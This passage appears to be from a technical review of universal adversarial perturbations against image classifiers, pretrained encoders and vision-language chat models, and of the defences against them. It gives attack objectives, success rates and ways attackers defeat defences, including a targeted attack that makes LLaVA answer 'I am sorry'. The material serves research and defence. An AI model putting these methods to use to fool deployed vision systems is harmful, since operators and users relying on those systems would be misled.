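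Their own attack cuts a random piece covering 10% of the photograph and enlarges it to full size. It adds the same noise to the whole photograph $x$ and to the enlarged piece $\hat x$, then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),t)+\mathcal{L}(f(\hat x+\delta),t)-\lambda\cos\big(f_l(x+\delta),\,f_l(\hat x+\delta)\big),$$

where $f_l$ gives the values at a middle layer of the surrogate and λ is 0.001. The last term rewards noise that makes the two views look alike to the network. With a budget of 16 steps and 300 rounds, the targeted success rates on other models were as follows:

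| Surrogate and victim | Existing attack | With self-universality |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 44.3% | 54.2% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 18.4% | 39.4% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Three surrogates together, average of four victims | 38.5% | 54.5% |

These results use the cross-entropy loss. With a loss that raises the target's score directly, the average for three surrogates rose only from 65.9% to 69.2%.

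Using the enlarged pieces without the similarity term raised average transfer from 9.8% to 10.9%, and adding the term raised it to 15.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from making the network's internal response the same across views. Pieces from the centre and the corners worked about equally well, so they didn't have to show the main subject. They did have to come from a photograph, because replacing them with random noise reduced success on ResNet-50 to 3.1%, far below the existing attack's 18.4%.

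Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, found that rescaling the image more strongly while computing the attack improves transfer, much as extra training images do for attacks that learn from large datasets. They argue that a network responds to different things in an image at different sizes. For example, ResNet-50's confidence in "vase" and other labels changed considerably as they rescaled a photograph of a vase. An attack that covers many scales has to overcome more of these competing labels. Their method, which also rotates and flips images and rescales separate blocks, reached an average targeted transfer rate of 79.8%, nearly 20 points above the best earlier transformation.

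These results seem to conflict with the finding by Park and colleagues that universal noise transfers worse than image-specific noise. But the two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Wei and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise compared | Two kinds, each computed for a single image | One kind computed for a single image, the other for many |
| Possible labels | 1,000 | 10 |
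| Size of the noise | Up to 16 steps per value | About 4 steps per value on average |
| Computation for a single image | 300 rounds | 10 rounds |

The first difference matters most. Wei and colleagues compared kinds of noise that could each use the whole budget on one photograph, and found that the kind fitted less closely to a single view transferred better. Park and colleagues compared such noise with patterns that had to work on many photographs, and so lost much of the information that image-specific noise can hold. A moderate amount of variety could therefore help transfer by keeping the noise from fitting the surrogate too closely, while full universality could hurt transfer more than it helps.

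The remaining differences in noise size, labels and training might also change the ranking, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. One result from Park and colleagues does favour variety, since patterns computed from many altered copies of one photograph transferred less well than patterns computed from different photographs.

Wei and colleagues' correlation also doesn't show that working on other photographs causes better transfer to other models, because random resizing could improve both separately. Noise can transfer well to another model while still depending almost entirely on its own photograph. For example, noise from FOA-Attack, which compares random crops of the images, transferred to GPT-4o on most of the photographs it was fitted to but on almost no others.

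## What weakens or blocks the attack?

A universal pattern gives the defender an advantage that image-specific noise does not, since many attacked images contain exactly the same noise.

### Averaging the attacked images

Suppose a defender has $n$ images that all carry the same perturbation δ. Write each clean photograph as $x_i=\mu+r_i$, where μ is the pixel-by-pixel average of ordinary photographs and $r_i$ is whatever makes this photograph different. The average of the attacked images is then

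$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i+\delta)=\delta+\mu+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i .$$

The pattern keeps its full strength, while the differences between photographs mostly cancel. If they are independent and have standard deviation σ, their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For a pixel value that typically varies by 60 steps between photographs and a pattern that raises it by 16:

| Images averaged | Contribution of the pattern | Typical leftover from the photographs |
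|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 60 |
| 25 | 16 | 12 |
| 100 | 16 | 6 |
| 400 | 16 | 3 |

A defender who knows μ and has 400 images can estimate the pattern to within a few steps and subtract it from every image. The remaining error behaves like weak random noise, which hardly affects most models.

In practice, the defender has to estimate μ from clean photographs of a similar kind. Outdoor pictures are often brighter at the top, for example, so subtracting an average of indoor pictures from them would leave a false pattern. Attacked images may also be rare. If only 1% of a website's uploads carry the noise, the average contains the pattern at only 1% of its strength, and the defender needs about 10,000 times as many images for the same precision.

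A defender who compares images in pairs needs far fewer of them to detect a shared pattern. Suppose the defender removes the smooth shading from each image, leaving mostly fine detail. The pattern shifts each pixel up or down by 10 steps, and the photograph's own detail has a standard deviation of 10. The defender multiplies the two images' values pixel by pixel and averages the products over 10,000 pixels. The expected average is 100 if the images share the pattern and 0 if they don't, and chance moves either result by only one or two. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are not independent, so the two cases would be harder to tell apart, but even two images could be enough.

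An attacker can respond by using several patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five nearly unrelated patterns for the same network by shuffling the images used to compute them. If an attacker uses ten patterns equally often, two attacked photographs share a pattern only 10% of the time. The attacker could also shift the pattern by a few pixels from image to image, since universal patterns still work after some shifting, and the defender would then have to search over shifts. A detector that looks for repeated patterns would also raise some false alarms, because watermarks and dirt on a lens repeat too. If the attacker sends only one image, the defender has nothing to compare it with.

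### Networks that detect or remove the noise

Other defences are trained to recognise universal patterns. Akhtar, Liu and Mian placed a small "rectifying" network in front of a classifier and trained it to remove universal patterns computed for that classifier. Ruan and Dai added "shadow" classifiers that identify attacked images and reject them. Both methods can work on a single image, but they make the model larger and slower.

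They also assume the attacker does not know about the defence, as *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* points out. An attacker who has a copy of the rectifying network can treat it as the first layers of the model and compute gradients through both. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) notes that such attackers had already defeated similar filters designed to counter image-specific noise.

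### Training on shared noise

A more direct defence is to train the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. For universal noise, the defender solves

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_j|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $w$ stands for the classifier's weights and $y_i$ for the correct label of image $x_i$. The inner problem looks for the most damaging pattern, and the outer one adjusts the weights to withstand it.

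Computing a new universal pattern after every change of the weights would take far too long. Shafahi and colleagues keep one pattern throughout training and update it a little at a time:

1. Add the current pattern to a batch of images.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on those images.
3. Adjust the pattern to raise the loss, and cut it back to the budget.
4. Carry the adjusted pattern over to the next batch.

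This takes about twice as long as ordinary training. The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 steps:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Image-specific noise, computed in one step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Image-specific noise, computed in seven steps | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal noise | 93.5% | 91.8% |

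Universal training lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points and gave better protection than the much slower seven-step method. On ImageNet, with the older network AlexNet and a budget of 10 steps, accuracy on clean images fell further, from 56.4% to 49.5%, while accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%. A version that updates the weights and the pattern together takes almost no extra time, but its accuracy under attack was only 28.3%. For the larger ResNet-101, universal training raised accuracy under attack from 7.2% to 74.4%.

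All these attacks were untargeted, but the results also apply to targeted ones, which must cause errors too. With the strongest pattern the researchers found on CIFAR-10, the model misread only 8.2% of images, so no targeted pattern could succeed on a larger share unless their search missed a stronger one.

The protection does not extend to noise made separately for each image, against which the same CIFAR-10 classifier was right only 17.2% of the time.

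### Between one image and all of them

Shared adversarial training, from Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, computes one pattern for each small group of training images. With a batch of 128 images and groups of 64, every training step uses two patterns. Groups of one would make this the same as ordinary adversarial training, which makes new noise for each image. The method computes each pattern from scratch, so the pattern is always based on the model's current weights. Training takes no longer than ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, each pass through the data took 189 seconds, compared with more than 3,000 for each of two earlier defences against universal noise.

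*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* measures robustness by how large a universal pattern must be to make the classifier misread 75% of images:

| Images | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Pattern size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, no loss of accuracy | 93.3% | 22.7 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, some loss of accuracy | 90% | 44.1 steps |
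| 200 ImageNet classes | Ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 steps |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Shared, no loss of accuracy | 77.6% | 15.0 steps |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Shared, some loss of accuracy | 72.7% | 25.6 steps |

These are the sizes of the smallest patterns the researchers found, so a better attack might need less noise. A defence that doesn't stop every pattern can still be useful if it forces the attacker to use noise that is plain to see, as it is at 44 steps.

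The same work includes a test against targeted universal noise. The model labels every pixel of a street scene, and the attacker wants it to output the labels of a specific different scene, whatever the camera shows. The attack succeeds if at least 95% of the pixels, on average, get the attacker's labels. The researchers chose versions of the two defences that lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions by about the same amount, from 49.3% to roughly 45%.

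| Training | Targeted universal noise | Untargeted universal noise | Targeted image-specific noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 steps | 8.5 steps | about 3 steps |
| Image-specific noise | 62.5 steps | 25 steps | 11 steps |
| Shared noise | 111.7 steps | 47.8 steps | 5.9 steps |

With shared training, the targeted universal attack needed more than five times as much noise, even though the training used only untargeted noise. At that strength, the pattern covered most of the original picture and showed parts of the target scene. The evaluation used one target scene and 16 test images, so the exact noise levels may not generalise.

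Training on either image-specific or universal noise gave better protection against attacks of the same kind. The researchers suggest this is because image-specific noise can weaken what is already in a picture, such as the edge of a particular window, as well as add parts of the target. A universal pattern is computed before the attacker has seen the picture, so it can't cancel that edge and has to add stronger parts of the target. A model that learns to ignore added structure is therefore well protected against universal noise but still vulnerable to noise that weakens existing features. This explanation also fits the evidence that universal patterns carry much of the target on their own.

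### Guarantees for every possible pattern

Robustness tests can only cover the patterns that someone has tried. Certification is a mathematical proof that no pattern within the budget can do more than a stated amount of damage, including patterns nobody has found. The proof can give a better guarantee for universal noise than for image-specific noise. Here is an invented case with two images and only two possible patterns:

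| Noise | Image A | Image B | Share misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 on both | Misread | Correct | 50% |
| Pattern 2 on both | Correct | Misread | 50% |
| The worse pattern for each | Misread | Misread | 100% |

Suppose that for each of two images, some noise pattern makes the model misclassify it, but no single pattern works on both. If the attacker has to use the same pattern for both images, the defender can guarantee that the model gets at least one of them right. That guarantee disappears if the attacker can choose new noise for each image, so the defender can't establish it by checking the images separately. The proof has to track the same noise pattern δ through the model for both images at once, which takes more computation.

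In general, the worst average loss from a universal pattern is never higher than the worst average loss from image-specific noise, because an image-specific attacker could always choose the same pattern every time. Losses from patterns shared by small groups lie in between:

$$\text{universal}\ \le\ \text{shared by a group}\ \le\ \text{image-specific}.$$

Shared adversarial training prepares a model for a threat somewhat stronger than a universal pattern but much weaker than new noise for each image. The model therefore loses less accuracy on unmodified images than it would if trained against per-image noise.

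A certificate can also cover a targeted attack if "misread" in the table is replaced with "read as the target". The guaranteed limit may then be much lower, because few of the patterns that cause errors cause the specific error the attacker wants. But a proof about 100 particular photographs covers only those 100, and extending it to new photographs requires a statistical argument about how similar they are to the original ones.

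### Protecting a pretrained encoder

The owner of a chat model or search engine often starts from someone else's encoder and may have no labels for training it. *Robust CLIP* describes a way to fine-tune CLIP's image encoder without labels. The method trains the encoder to give a perturbed image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image.

If this worked perfectly, it would limit both universal and image-specific attacks. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, the source and target have a similarity of 0.2, and no noise within the budget can move the source's embedding by more than 0.5. The perturbed image's embedding then has a similarity of at least 0.875 to the original and at most about 0.65 to the target. But training does not guarantee such a limit. The targeted attacks on LLaVA in that work also used image-specific noise.

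Ordinary fine-tuning offers little protection. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) computed untargeted universal patterns on public encoders without knowing what the encoders would later be used for. The patterns still worked well after the researchers fine-tuned the whole encoder on a new task, and also after they pruned it (removed some of its weights). Adversarial training of the encoder weakened the attack only slightly, and a larger perturbation budget restored it.

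This seems to contradict the results for shared adversarial training because the tests measure different things. Mummadi and colleagues count a model as more robust if the attack needs more noise to fool it. Whether that makes the defence successful depends on how much noise can be added before people notice.

A defence from 2026 combines several encoders. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, call it ZePAD. Two of its encoders are public ones, trained by different methods, which the defender fine-tunes on attacked images. The third trains only on the defender's own clean images. Each encoder has its own classification head, and the more confident ones count for more. If $m$ is the probability a head gives to its top label, its weight is proportional to

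$$m\,e^{3(m-0.5)} .$$

Heads with top probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 get weights of about 70%, 19% and 12%. The idea is that the third encoder will be more confident on clean images and the other two on attacked ones.

Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD against the attack by Zhou and colleagues with a budget of 10 steps. These are averages over eleven kinds of encoder trained on CIFAR-10:

| Images in the new task | Clean, no defence | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, ZePAD |
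|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.6% | 22.4% | 78.3% |
| STL10 (objects) | 82.6% | 82.5% | 52.0% | 73.1% |
| ANIMALS10 | 88.5% | 98.1% | 54.2% | 88.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 79.2% | 94.5% | 17.2% | 74.9% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 63.1% | 73.4% | 33.2% | 62.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.4% | 94.6% | 13.1% | 87.0% |

ZePAD appears to improve accuracy on clean images, but much of the gain on house numbers and traffic signs probably comes from extra training. ZePAD uses three encoders, one of them trained on the new task's own images, and it is compared with a single encoder that never saw them. When the researchers adversarially fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and then used the result for house numbers, accuracy was 77.1% on clean images and 59.5% on attacked ones.

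ZePAD's measured gain also depends on the baseline. For one encoder trained on ImageNet and tested on STL10, the paper reports an undefended accuracy of 66.1% in its main comparison but 82.0% in its discussion of an earlier defence, Gen-AF. ZePAD reached 82.1%, which is a large gain over the first figure but almost no change from the second. Gen-AF raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.0% to 68.7%.

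Another experiment suggests that much of ZePAD's protection comes from having encoders the attacker did not target. For one encoder tested on animal photographs, accuracy under attack was 35.5% without a defence. Combining the encoders without adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 59.4%, and adding the fine-tuning raised it to 74.7%. An attacker who knew all three encoders could average gradients over them, as attackers already do with several surrogates.

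ZePAD can also detect attacked images by checking whether the two fine-tuned encoders are more confident than the third by at least 0.1. Unlike the averaging method, this needs only one image, but it is unreliable, with average detection accuracy ranging from 82.5% on CIFAR-10 to 63.9% on house numbers. All these tests used untargeted noise, so they do not show how well ZePAD would resist a pattern aimed at a particular picture.

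### Changing the image before the model receives it

A service can alter every incoming image to try to damage the noise. Resizing, for example, often averages neighbouring pixels. If a row of the pattern alternates between +16 and −16, averaging the values in pairs gives 0 and the noise disappears. If the row instead runs +16, +16, −16, −16, the averages are +16 and −16, and the noise survives at full strength. JPEG compression similarly discards fine detail while preserving broader shapes.

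Universal patterns often consist largely of fine detail, so these steps should weaken a pattern made without them in mind. But the attacker can include them in the computation. If $T$ is a random change such as resizing or compression, the attacker minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x_i+\delta)),\,t\big)\Big]$$

within the usual budget. The result is a pattern that works on average across many versions of each image. UnivIntruder already uses random rotations and shifts in this way, mainly to improve transfer.

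Adding random noise is a poor defence because it leaves the pattern in place. As Zhou and colleagues added more noise, accuracy on clean images dropped significantly, but the attack lost little of its effect.

Lu and colleagues report that their targeted pattern still worked on commercial chat models after several kinds of defensive preprocessing. This is the preprocessing result most relevant to image-agnostic targeted attacks.

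Fang, Fang and Wang (*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, 2026) also tested a targeted universal attack on the open chat model LLaVA. They tried three defences: random resizing and padding, JPEG compression, and diffusion restoration. In diffusion restoration, a generative model adds noise to the image and then removes it, ideally along with the perturbation. They report that their attack withstood these defences better than the attacks they compared it with.

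Their attack changes the user's prompt as well as the image, however, so the test is weaker evidence about the image noise than it seems. The goal was to make the model answer "I am sorry", and the researchers measured how similar its answers were to that phrase. In a separate test on LLaVA, the average similarity was 0.87 with both changes, 0.69 with only the image noise, 0.68 with only the altered prompt and about 0.42 with no attack. A defence could therefore remove the image noise completely and the attack could still look fairly successful.

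### Stickers on the lens

An attacker can also tamper with the camera, whereas all the defences so far assume that the attacker changes a digital file. In 2019, Li, Schmidt and Kolter showed that a translucent sticker on a camera could add nearly the same pattern to every picture it takes. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* cites this as a realistic use of universal noise, along with the finding by Metzen and colleagues that such noise can hide pedestrians from a model that labels street scenes.

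A sticker is less precise than digital noise. It mixes its own colour with the light from the scene, so the change it makes depends partly on the scene. If a spot on the sticker is 10% opaque and has a brightness of 200, a pixel value of 100 becomes 110 and a value of 250 becomes 245, so the spot brightens dark areas and darkens very bright ones. A sticker close to the lens is also out of focus, so it can produce only soft shapes. This is a serious restriction, because in experiments on spatial frequency by Zhang and colleagues, forcing a universal pattern to be smooth made it much less effective.

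Averaging works well against a sticker on a moving car, because the scenery changes while the sticker stays in place. With a fixed security camera, the walls and pavement stay in place too, so the defender would need pictures from before the sticker appeared to tell the sticker from the background.

### Patches that replace pixels

A patch covers part of the picture instead of adding faint noise to all of it. If $m$ is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, and $p$ is the patch itself, the attacked image is

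$$x\odot(1-m)+p\odot m ,$$

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Nothing limits how far the covered pixels may change, so a value of 200 can become 30. In 2017, Brown and colleagues made a universal patch that causes classifiers to return a chosen class, which Shafahi and colleagues describe as a targeted universal attack. (Some researchers use the word more loosely. Fang and colleagues call their pattern a patch in places, but they add it to the whole image.)

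Zhou and colleagues used the same method to make two untargeted attacks, a patch and a noise pattern. The patch covered 3% of the picture, in the bottom right corner, while the noise covered all of it with a budget of 10 steps. They tested 14 kinds of encoder trained on ImageNet. On average, the noise changed between 66.9% and 83.0% of the labels, depending on the encoder, and the patch changed between 91.4% and 94.7%.

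Adversarial training had no effect on the patch. This is expected, because that training prepares a model for small changes across the whole image, while a patch makes large changes in a small area.

The patch is much easier to find than faint noise, however. People can see it, and every attacked image has the same pixel values where the patch covers it. If the patch is always in the same corner, a defender can locate it by comparing two attacked images. Finding faint noise takes a statistical comparison, because the noise is mixed with the photograph's own content.
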